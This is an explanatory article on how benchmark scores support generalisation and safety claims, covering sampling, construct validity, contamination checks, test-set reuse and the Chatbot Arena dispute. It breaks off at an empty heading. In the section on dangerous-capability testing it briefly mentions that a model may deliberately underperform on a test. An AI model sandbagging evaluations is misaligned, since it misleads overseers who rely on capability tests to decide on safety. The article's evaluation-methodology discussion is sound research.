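# Benchmark accuracy, generalisation claims and error analysis in AI assurance reports

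## What a benchmark score is and what it is used to claim

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to measure and compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. The items may be exam questions, photographs, broken programs or customer messages. An evaluator runs the model on each item, marks each output by the rule, and reports a total, usually the percentage of items the model got right. Companies also cite these scores outside research. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes chief executives reciting to shareholders their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

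The shareholders presumably want to know how the model will do on work other than those 14,042 questions, as does a hospital choosing software. A generalisation claim is a statement that performance on tested items will hold for untested items, settings or users. Nearly every practical use of a benchmark score relies on such a claim, stated or not.

### Building, running and scoring a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the modern benchmark to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had funded AI research on the strength of grand promises and struggled to tell whether any of it was working. In the late 1980s DARPA switched to narrow problems, with public data for building models and unseen data for testing them. The paper divides this kind of benchmark into four parts: a problem that specifies what the model must predict, a standard dataset,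 a metric, and a public ranking. In MNIST, a famous early benchmark, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image, and the metric is accuracy. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers regard it as solved.

Each part of a benchmark involves choices that the final score doesn't show. The builders of ImageNet, the image-labelling benchmark at the centre of the deep-learning boom of the 2010s, took pictures from web searches, had at least ten crowd workers label each one, and threw out labels on which the workers disagreed. Each picture has one official label, although roughly a fifth have several plausible ones. To compensate, the scoring rule allows five guesses. A model gets full marks if it names the official breed of dog, even if its other guesses include a tiger and a shovel, but no marks if it names several closely related breeds and misses the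 official one.

An evaluator testing a language model also has to choose a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and settings used to run the model on the test. The score measures how the model and harness perform together.

Developers divide their data before building a model from it. Suppose a health service wants a triage assistant that marks incoming messages as urgent or not, and it has 2,000 past messages that nurses have already labelled. The developer puts 1,600 of them into a training set, from which the model learns. Another 200 form a validation set, which the developer uses to compare several versions and pick the best. The last 200 are the test set, which the developer doesn't use until the design is final. Accuracy on the training set would be a poor guide to future accuracy because a model can memorise the answers. Accuracy on the validation set is also a poor guide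 because the developer chose the winning version for doing well on those 200 messages, and part of its lead was luck.

### From test accuracy to future accuracy

Suppose the finished assistant marks 172 of the 200 test messages correctly, or 86%. This score describes 200 old messages that don't need to be triaged again. *Machine Learning Automation Toolbox (MLaut)* (2019) states that performance on test data is of no empirical use without some guarantee about future data.

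The target population is the cases, users and conditions that the claim is about, and *p* is the share of messages in that population that the finished assistant would mark correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, the expected score on a message drawn at random from the population is *p*, and so is the expected average over *n* messages drawn in the same way. If the draws are also independent of one another, the law of large numbers says that the average approaches *p* as *n* grows, because lucky and unlucky draws tend to cancel.

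Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that suffice for the argument: the test data must be independent of the model, the items must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. None of these conditions requires understanding how the model works, which is why the argument has worked so well for models that nobody understands. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) explains why the second condition matters. When training and test data come from the same distribution, every correlation the model learned in training appears in the test with the same characteristics, so the evaluator need not ask whether the model relies on good or bad reasons.

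A test set easily loses its independence from the models it is used to evaluate. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, points out that a developer who tests many models on one test set and keeps the best will underestimate that model's true error, sometimes substantially. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that when *k* models are fixed without looking at the *n* test items, their scores differ from the true values by an amount on the order of √(log *k* / *n*). If each new model uses earlier test results, the bias can reach √(*k* / *n*). For 100 models and 10,000 items, ignoring constants, these formulas give about 2 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second. In practice, popular benchmarks have shown far less bias after years of reuse than the second formula would suggest, which the paper attributes to similarity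 among competing models.

Three other problems do more damage, and each breaks the argument at a different place.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or their equivalents, in the training data. If a model memorises these items, it is no longer independent of the test. For example, a program that stores the 200 test messages with their labels and marks every other message "not urgent" would score 100%, even if the 200 messages were a perfect random sample. Its chance of getting a *test* message right is no longer *p*.

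Distribution shift is a difference between the cases tested and the cases met in use. It breaks the assumption that the test items came from the target population. If the invented health service tests its assistant on messages from adults and then opens the line to parents of infants, the 86% remains a sound estimate for adults. No calculation on the 200 test messages can show whether the assistant is less accurate for the parents, because the test included none of their messages.

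A subtler problem is a shortcut, which is a regularity in a dataset that predicts the right answer without the skill the test is meant to measure. Suppose clinic staff forwarded most of the urgent messages in the invented dataset, and forwarded messages begin with "FWD". An assistant that reads only those three letters could do well on the training, validation and test sets, and all three of the conditions above may still hold. The 86% is a correct forecast as long as staff keep forwarding urgent messages. If patients start to write in directly, the target population has changed and the forecast fails. The claim that the assistant *recognises urgency* would be false from the start, because it rests on the further, mistaken assumption that correct answers on this test require that ability. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability or property it is said to measure, and random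 sampling does nothing to ensure it.

The first condition is in doubt for language models. They train on huge crawls of the web, and at the time of testing the evaluator neither knows nor controls what their training data contains, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps its datasets from developers for this reason.

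Sculley and colleagues go further and call the assumption of identical distributions "broken beyond repair" for generative AI. They argue that a good test item should not resemble the training data, because people want these models to succeed at tasks that are new to the models. That seems right for claims about general reasoning, but less clearly right for the triage assistant, whose users will mostly send messages much like last year's and whose owners need to know how accurate it is on those messages.

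### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Even when every condition holds, the same 86% can be used to measure two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls them benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed benchmark, in effect the share of its items that the model answers correctly. Generalised accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark, so it is an expected value over a wider population that the items are taken to represent.

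The two are often nearly equal, but their uncertainty differs a great deal. Suppose the invented triage assistant has two versions, each of which always gives the same output for the same message. Version A marks 172 of the 200 test messages correctly (86%) and version B marks 164 (82%). A's benchmark accuracy is 4 points higher than B's, and this difference has no uncertainty because anyone who reruns the test will get the same result.

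For generalised accuracy the question is whether A would also win on other messages of this kind. Suppose the versions differ in correctness on 40 of the 200, with A right on 24 of these and B right on 16. If they were equally good across the population, each such disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, and 40 tosses split 24 to 16 or more unevenly about 27% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for A's advantage runs from roughly −2 to +10 points. So A is better on the benchmark, and the data do not show that it is better in general. (They do not show that the versions are equal, either.)

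Language models' answers usually vary from run to run, which adds some uncertainty to benchmark accuracy too. More runs per item reduce this uncertainty, but they cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. NIST's *New Report*, which announces NIST AI 800-3, shows the effect on GPQA-Diamond, a set of questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The intervals are wider for generalised accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models may differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalised accuracy. It also notes that evaluators may report a plain average without making clear which of these accuracies they mean. NIST AI 800-3 offers statistical models for estimating generalised accuracy more precisely.

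The definition of generalised accuracy depends heavily on what "similar" means. If the health service drew its test messages at random from last year's inbox, the wider population is that inbox, and it is clear which messages belong to it. If experts wrote exam-style questions for the test, there is no such list, and the population is whatever questions such experts might have written instead. Neither population is the same as the inputs the system receives in deployment.

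### How far beyond the test a score reaches

Freiesleben and Zezulka set out the further inferences and what each one requires. The table applies four of these inferences to the invented triage assistant.

| Inference | Claim about the assistant | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It is about 86% accurate on messages like those tested | Independence from the test data, proper sampling, enough items |
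| Extrapolation | It does as well on other test sets, such as another clinic's messages | Stable performance across related problems and data; scores that remain informative under other metrics |
| Conceptualisation | It is good at triage | Items that capture the task and its range of cases; a metric that reflects success at it |
| Decision | The service should use it to order the queue | A decision rule that reflects real costs and benefits, is fair across groups and has no harmful effects on the wider system |

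Generalised accuracy covers the first row. The authors compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, because one failed step can undermine the whole inference even if the others are sound. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (2026) adds that the steps may all be sound and still not connect. In its legal-research case, benchmark evidence and a deployment study each hold up, but neither builds on the other. The triage assistant could have the same problem. A benchmark might show that it marks messages accurately, and a hospital trial might show that nurses answer sooner with software of this type. If the trial used another product or other patients, the two findings cannot be combined into a claim about this assistant.

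People disagree about how pessimistic this should make us about benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice on draft guidance, says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective but are particularly useful where time, expertise or resources are short. A fixed test also lets a second party repeat the measurement and lets everyone compare models on the same items.

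Scores also often help predict performance beyond the test itself. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet using the original procedure, the models that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones, and the ranking has also held on other image datasets. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimated the abilities of 41 language models on one mathematics benchmark and used the estimates to predict which items each model would get right on another. The predictions reached a mean AUC between 0.77 and 0.86. AUC is the chance that the method ranks an item the model gets right above one it gets wrong, and guessing gives 0.5.

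Critics reply that a score alone does not show how far a result generalises. On the rebuilt ImageNet, the models did about 11% to 14% worse, though their ranking did not change. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, say that some evaluation results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting", and they list as an open question how well pre-deployment tests predict performance after deployment. Researchers at Princeton University applied twelve reliability metrics to 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs. They call their findings preliminary but consistent with field reports of a gap between AI agents' benchmark performance and their real-world results. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests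 may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

Specifying what the score is for resolves much of the disagreement. The best evidence in favour of benchmarks concerns *order*, meaning which model is better or which items are harder for it. Someone deciding whether a system is safe enough needs a *level*, such as the share of urgent messages it will miss, and levels do not carry over beyond the benchmark. Even the order is less reliable than it was. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models on benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking.

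### Assurance reports and safety cases

Levels matter most in assurance reports, which give the evidence on which others are asked to trust a system for a stated use. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues wrote *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) for the US Department of Defense. They define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. They warn that testing is often limited because it can require more data than anyone can feasibly collect.

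Developers, the firms that deploy their systems and outside specialists all carry out assurance. The readers are more varied. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) mentions consumers who want products to work as intended, businesses deciding whether to invest, and regulators monitoring compliance. Few of them can rerun the tests, so they depend on the report. They can't yet rely much on the assurer's reputation either, because the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in the British market and says the quality of their goods and services is "currently unclear". Outside scrutiny of the largest developers is growing, however. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal models and systems, with reports to follow.

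A safety case is a more demanding document. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in one particular setting. It has a scope (where the argument holds), objectives (what counts as safe enough), arguments and evidence. The developer normally writes it, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Good test results therefore do not amount to a safety case on their own, because somebody still has to explain why they are enough.

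Developers sometimes cite a low benchmark score as evidence of safety. In a safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues, the developer argues that a model lacks the capability to cause catastrophic harm even if it tries, and cites tests of dangerous capabilities in support. The developer is generalising from failure on the tests to failure elsewhere, including with better prompts and tools than the evaluators used. The sketch therefore includes a safety margin that covers a year of expected improvements in prompting and surrounding software. Once developments exceed that margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

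Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think this approach relies too much on testing a finished product. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and in established practice a safety case follows a system from early design to decommissioning. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the argument for their safety.

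## Stating the claim and fixing the analysis before testing

Test results can support a safety argument only if somebody has stated what they are meant to show. Suppose the invented health service now has a newer version of its triage assistant and a larger test set of 1,000 past messages, 100 of which nurses labelled urgent. The assistant classifies 920 correctly, so its benchmark accuracy is 92%. Its developer writes, "The assistant is 92% accurate and performs well at triage."

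It is hard to imagine a result that would prove the second half of that sentence wrong, because the developer hasn't said which version performs well, on whose messages, or what counts as "well". The 92% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a program that marks every message "not urgent" would score 90% on this test and miss every urgent message.

### A claim that could turn out false

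A testable claim for the invented assistant might read:

> Version 2.1, run with the prompt and settings archived on 1 March, will mark as urgent more than 90% of the messages that two nurses, without seeing its output, judge to need a same-day reply. It will mark no more than 10% of other messages as urgent. It will catch at least as many urgent messages as the duty nurse who sorts the inbox now. The claim covers messages written in English by adults to the service's own inbox over the next six months. It does not cover messages about children or messages with photographs.

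The version and the harness come first because a score applies only to one exact combination of them. Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) is a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 it listed a score for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that the model it had scored was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. The site then added the published version separately. Until then, anyone who downloaded Llama 4 Maverick because of its score got a different model from the one tested.

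The threshold should come from the decision the test will inform. For tests of dangerous capabilities, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) recommends starting from the decision-maker's safety needs, working out the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, and only then designing the tests. Likewise, before the triage service learns how many urgent messages the assistant misses, it should decide how many it can accept leaving unanswered for longer. Otherwise, it will tend to set the threshold just below the score. The service also needs a rule for uncertainty. If it requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 90%, the assistant must catch at least 96 of the 100 urgent test messages.

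The comparator matters because 90% would be better than a duty nurse who catches 80% but worse than one who catches 99%. Exclusions make a claim easier to support, but the service has to enforce them. If parents will write to the inbox regardless of the instructions, the service needs a way to divert their messages, or the system will still receive messages that the claim doesn't cover.

### Five kinds of claim

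Claims about the same assistant can be much weaker or much stronger than this one. The table lists five kinds of claim, roughly in order of how much evidence they need.

| Kind of claim | Example for the invented assistant | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on these items | It marked 920 of these 1,000 messages correctly | An accurate record of the run |
| Performance on similar items | It is about 92% accurate on messages of this kind | Items sampled from a defined population and new to the model, with an interval |
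| Performance under named changes | It does as well on misspelt messages and at a second clinic | A test of each named change |
| Performance in actual use | Patients with urgent problems get answers sooner | A study of the working service, including what nurses do with the labels |
| Near-absence of a rare serious failure | It almost never marks a heart attack "not urgent" | A great many cases where the failure could occur, and usually further reasons from outside the test |

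A wider claim needs more evidence because, as Freiesleben and Zezulka point out, it rests on more steps. The last kind of claim is also hard to support because relevant cases are scarce. If three of the 1,000 messages describe heart attacks, the service learns very little from a perfect record on those three, and no amount of success on prescription queries makes up for that.

Reports often have evidence for the first or second kind of claim but word their conclusion as the fourth or fifth. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), on tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, proposes that evaluators publish the claim their data support rather than the raw observation. Instead of writing "We found no failures", they would give the failure rate that the test was large enough to detect for each category of harm.

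### Whether the test measures what the claim names

"Performs well at triage" names an ability, so it also depends on construct validity. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to check it. One can ask whether the items cover every important aspect of the ability (content validity), whether scores agree with scores on tests of similar abilities but not of different ones (convergent and discriminant validity), and whether scores predict later performance (predictive validity).

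A benchmark can fail these checks even if all its answers are correct. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score wouldn't predict how well a language model handles larger numbers, which such models struggle with. A benchmark can also partly measure whether a model follows the required answer format, as when the triage assistant writes "call the patient now" but the scoring program accepts only the word "urgent".

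Bean and colleagues examined how benchmark builders handle such problems, starting with 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search for language-model benchmarks left 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers recorded how each article defined what it was measuring, chose its items, scored the answers and defended its conclusions.

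Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% drew even some of their items at random from a defined set of tasks, the step that gives "similar items" a clear meaning. Just over half (53.4%) presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

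These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reviewers can presumably agree more easily on whether an article reports a statistical test than on whether a definition is contested. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and there is no obvious reason to expect those to be better.

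A benchmark may be valid for one claim but not for a slightly broader one. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but they want more justification when the result is used to support claims about "logical reasoning". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) therefore starts from a claim, such as that near-future AI is capable of situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of its own circumstances), and then assesses whether each evaluation measures that property and covers all of it.

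The invented triage test has a gap of this kind. Its labels record what a nurse thought on reading each message, so it measures agreement with nurses. If a patient calmly describes indigestion but is having a heart attack, and the nurse and the assistant both mark the message "not urgent", the test counts a success. That may be enough for a service that wants to copy its nurses' sorting, but finding the patients in danger would require data on what happened to them afterwards.

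### Which way an error flatters

For a claim of competence, such as the triage claim, the main concern is a score that is too high. Leaked test items, shortcuts and lucky selection all inflate the score, making the system look safer than it is.

When evaluators test for a dangerous capability, such as helping to build a weapon, a low score is the reassuring result. A leaked test item therefore exaggerates the danger, which may lead to needless restrictions but doesn't falsely reassure anyone. The greater worry is weak elicitation, meaning too little work to get the model to show what it can do through better prompts, tools, further training or more computing time per question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says elicitation should aim for the capability that a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort. It warns that if a developer skips this work, somebody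 may discover a technique after release that makes the model's safeguards inadequate.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating such results as lower bounds on what a model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) agrees, recommends that developers publish the elicitation conditions beside the score, and adds that a model may deliberately underperform on a test. This advice is sound, but an argument that a model is safe because it is incapable needs an upper bound. The only way to support one is with evidence that the evaluators tried hard enough to elicit the capability, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concedes that nobody has settled how much effort is enough.

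Both errors can inflate a safeguard's published score. A filter may block 99% of harmful requests in a test because it was trained on those requests, or because the testers made little effort to get past it.

### What selection does without a plan

Pre-specification means writing down the claim, the test set, the scoring and the rule for passing before anyone sees the results, as clinical researchers do when they register a trial's protocol. Its main purpose is to stop people from choosing the result they like from many possible ones.

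A simple case shows how much choosing the best-scoring variant can inflate the reported accuracy. Suppose a developer tests ten variants of the triage assistant on the same 1,000 messages, and each has a true accuracy of exactly 92%. The standard error of each score is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000), or about 0.86 percentage points. If the variants make their errors independently, their scores are roughly like ten draws from a normal distribution centred on 92%. The largest of ten such draws is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best score is expected to be 1.54 × 0.86 ≈ 1.3 points too high, or about 93.3%, even though the chosen variant is no more accurate than the others.

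Real variants tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If every pair of variants has errors with correlation *ρ*, the expected inflation shrinks by a factor of about √(1 − *ρ*). *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, against 62% if their errors had been independent. That implies a correlation of very roughly 0.6, which would cut the inflation from 1.3 points to about 0.8. More test items also reduce it. With 50,000 items, as in the ImageNet test, even ten independent variants would gain only about 0.2 points.

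The developer has other choices to make besides the variant. Suppose 30 of the assistant's 80 errors had been blank replies. Accuracy is 92% if the developer counts them as errors, and 94.8% (920 out of 970) if the developer drops those messages. Either rule might be defensible if the developer adopts it in advance. For this reason, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks researchers to decide beforehand how to treat refused and malformed replies. It also asks them to disclose how many prompts and models they tried. A researcher who tested fifteen prompts before settling on one may have done nothing wrong, but readers will interpret the result differently if they know about the other fourteen.

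*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes registering the categories of harm, the failure rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria before testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, also records whether the evaluators publicly registered their scope and intended claims before they built the test.

Existing models are easy to test in secret, so a date on a plan doesn't prove that nobody had already seen results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses this by reserving the real test for models that did not yet exist. After a pilot on 14 existing models, its researchers registered their datasets, 11 configurations and exclusion rules on 25 March 2026, together with a rule for which future models would count. A developer assessing its own finished product would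 find this awkward, but an outside assessor could write the plan before receiving the system. Plans may also change for good reasons, and the report can list the changes, as *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, does for departures from its registered protocol.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena. The site turns its users' votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, on a scale like that of chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests, and an 11-point lead means winning about 52%.

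Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some companies could test many unreleased variants on the site and publish only the score they preferred. They collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 by asking anonymous models who had made them, and identified 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4. They proved that the highest of several noisy ratings is biased upward, as in the triage calculation. They also submitted one model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. (Several of the authors work at Cohere, a company that competes on the site.)

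Singh and colleagues were weakest on the size of the effect. They gave inconsistent figures for the simulated gain from private testing, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. Its own simulation put the bias at around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and it said the bias fades as new users vote on the released model. It also attributed the difference between the two identical copies to ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlap.

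The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* points out that a developer who tests many variants may pick one that is truly better or one that was just lucky. Benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find better variants, so only the effect of luck is bias.

The operators seem to be right that luck alone gains a developer far less than 100 points, but they are less convincing on disclosure. Their first response stressed that the site publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison complained that it did not address the company's freedom to choose that model from dozens and leave the other scores unpublished. A reader who sees one rating can't tell whether it was the only attempt or the best of 27. A variant that is truly better at winning votes on this site also may not be better at anything else, as the customised Llama 4 suggests.

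The site has since changed some of its rules. Arena's policy as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several private variants, but a model tested that way has a preliminary score until it receives enough new votes after its release. Companies that offer a model on the site before its public release must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release.

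New votes correct Arena's ratings, but a fixed benchmark has no similar source of new data. If the triage developer picks the luckiest of ten variants on 1,000 fixed messages, repeating the test on the same messages won't remove the extra 1.3 points.

### Reusing a test set

Researchers worried about overfitting to reused test sets long before language models. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants repeatedly submit models to a public ranking and the organisers then score the best entries on unused data. The second score frequently revealed significant overfitting to the data behind the public ranking. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presented an algorithm that lets analysts check many successive ideas against one test set with a guarantee against overfitting. According to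 *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), most people still used ordinary test sets.

Researchers who reused test sets to make choices have mostly avoided serious overfitting. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a later study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions, which found little sign of substantial overfitting. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect directly by training 36,000 small models on five benchmarks. They chose settings such as the learning rate once with a validation set and once with the test set. Choosing on the test set raised scores on every benchmark, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark reported in detail, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On the two image benchmarks, the two methods gave the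 same test score in more than 40% of runs. The ranking of models barely changed when the settings for every model were chosen on the test set, and the authors conclude that researchers should feel free to tune this way if they disclose it.

That conclusion suits research, where people mostly compare models, better than it suits assurance. Unlike random variation between runs, selection on the test set can only push a score up, so even a small bias matters when a system passes its threshold by a point. The precaution also takes little work. In the invented case, the developer chose the variant on a separate validation set and ran it on the 1,000 test messages once.

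## Checking whether the model has seen the test

Running the test only once stops a developer from picking a lucky variant, but it doesn't rule out that the model saw the test messages in training. Suppose the developer built the invented triage assistant on a language model that another company had trained on text from the web. If a nursing forum had published some of the 1,000 test messages with the right answers, the model may have trained on them, and its score would then partly measure memory.

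### How leaked items change a score

Let *f* be the share of test items that leaked into the training data, *m* the model's accuracy on the leaked items and *g* its accuracy on the clean ones. Then:

observed accuracy = *f* · *m* + (1 − *f*) · *g*

If 20% of the test items leaked and the model gets 95% of those right and 70% of the rest, it scores 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 75%, which is 5 points above its accuracy on clean items. The leak inflates the score by *f*(*m* − *g*), where *f* is the fraction of items that leaked, *m* is the model's accuracy on leaked items and *g* is its accuracy on clean items. The same leak therefore inflates a weak model's score more than a strong one's. If the model were 92% accurate on clean items, the leak would add only 0.6 points.

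An evaluator who knows which items leaked can drop them and report *g*. However, people copy out and discuss some questions more than others, so the remaining items may be harder or easier than the full set. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Zhe and Sakuma (2026) object that removing items changes the test and becomes unreliable when contamination is moderate or severe. They instead adjust the model's inputs slightly during the test to steer it away from memorised answers. This requires access to the model's internals and a second, less contaminated model.

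The formula also assumes that a leaked item raises the model's accuracy only on that item. Suppose the model learned from the 200 leaked messages what these nurses tend to call urgent, and its accuracy on the other 800 rose from 70% to 80%. The overall score would be 83%. Dropping the leaked messages lowers it to 80%, still 10 points above what the model would have scored without the leak.

Whether those 10 points are a problem depends on the claim. If the claim is about further messages to the same inbox, labelled by the same nurses, the assistant is 80% accurate on them, however it reaches its answers. If the claim is that the model can judge medical urgency, 80% may overstate how well it does so.

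The table lists the main ways to check for leaks, starting with those that need access to the training data.

| Check | Access needed | What it detects | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-overlap search | Training data | Copies and near-copies | Rewordings and translations | Little, once the data are available |
| Embedding search (matching by meaning) with a judge | Training data | Rewordings | Matches below the similarity cut-off; pairs the judge gets wrong | Heavy computing and hand-checking |
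| Membership inference (testing whether the model finds the items unusually predictable) | Usually the probabilities behind the model's output, and comparable unseen items | Familiarity with a set of items | Small leaks; it can also mistake a difference in style for a leak | Finding the unseen items |
| Completion of truncated items | The model's answers | Word-for-word recall | Anything learned but not memorised verbatim | Little |
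| Paraphrased items | The model's answers | Dependence on exact wording | Gains from training on rewordings | Writing and checking the paraphrases |
| Newly written matched test | The model's answers | Inflated scores on the old items | Gains that spread to all items of the same type | Writers, reviewers and difficulty checks |
| Items dated after training | The model's answers and a reliable training date | Inflated scores on older items | Old problems in new words | New items for each new model |
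| Sequestered test set | Cooperation between the developer and the test's keeper | Nothing directly; it prevents copying | Equivalent items from elsewhere | Secure facilities; outsiders can't inspect the items |

### Searching the training data

The simplest check is to search the training data for word-for-word copies of test items. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Developers have reached very different conclusions about how much contamination matters. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, note that Meta's Llama 3 report gave possible gains of up to 8 and 14 percentage points on two benchmarks, while OpenAI concluded in its GPT-4 report that contamination had very little effect overall.

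Text matching can't find a semantic duplicate, which is a training item that is worded differently from a test item but has essentially the same solution. A model that learns to solve the training item can therefore solve the test item too. For example, one problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found a training document containing a function that does this with different variable names and a different method.

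The researchers could search the training data of the language model Olmo 3 because its developers publish it. They took a 1% random sample of the pretraining data, the web-scale bulk of the text, and all of the post-training data, the smaller curated sets that follow. Together these came to about 260 GB. An embedding model converted each piece of text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. This step took about two days on eight H100 processors. For each test item in two programming benchmarks, the researchers took candidates from the most similar 0.1% of training items. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged 100 candidates from each of five training datasets.

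Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a benchmark of competition programming. The researchers also found that one of the post-training datasets contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported scores on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error.

The researchers compared the judge with their own labels for 190 pairs. It caught at least 96% of the pairs with equivalent tasks, but it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs where one task was only part of the other. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. The researchers call their prevalence figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates.

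That isn't quite safe, because a problem counts as contaminated if even one of its many candidates is flagged as a duplicate. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of pairs at random would make 63% of clean problems look contaminated if each had 100 candidates. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, which should have removed many such errors. For MBPP, about 40% of the close matches were duplicates, far more than judge error could explain, but the CodeForces figure looks less reliable.

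Developers' filters would have removed very few of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published filters and ran them on the pairs they had found. GPT-4's 50-character match removed the most CodeForces pairs, at 6.5%. The Olmo team's own filter removed 5.8%, and the one published for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8%. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. A developer's statement that it "decontaminated" its training data is therefore, at best, evidence that exact copies are rare, and the ZebraLogic error shows that even this can be wrong.

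### Gains on items that did not leak

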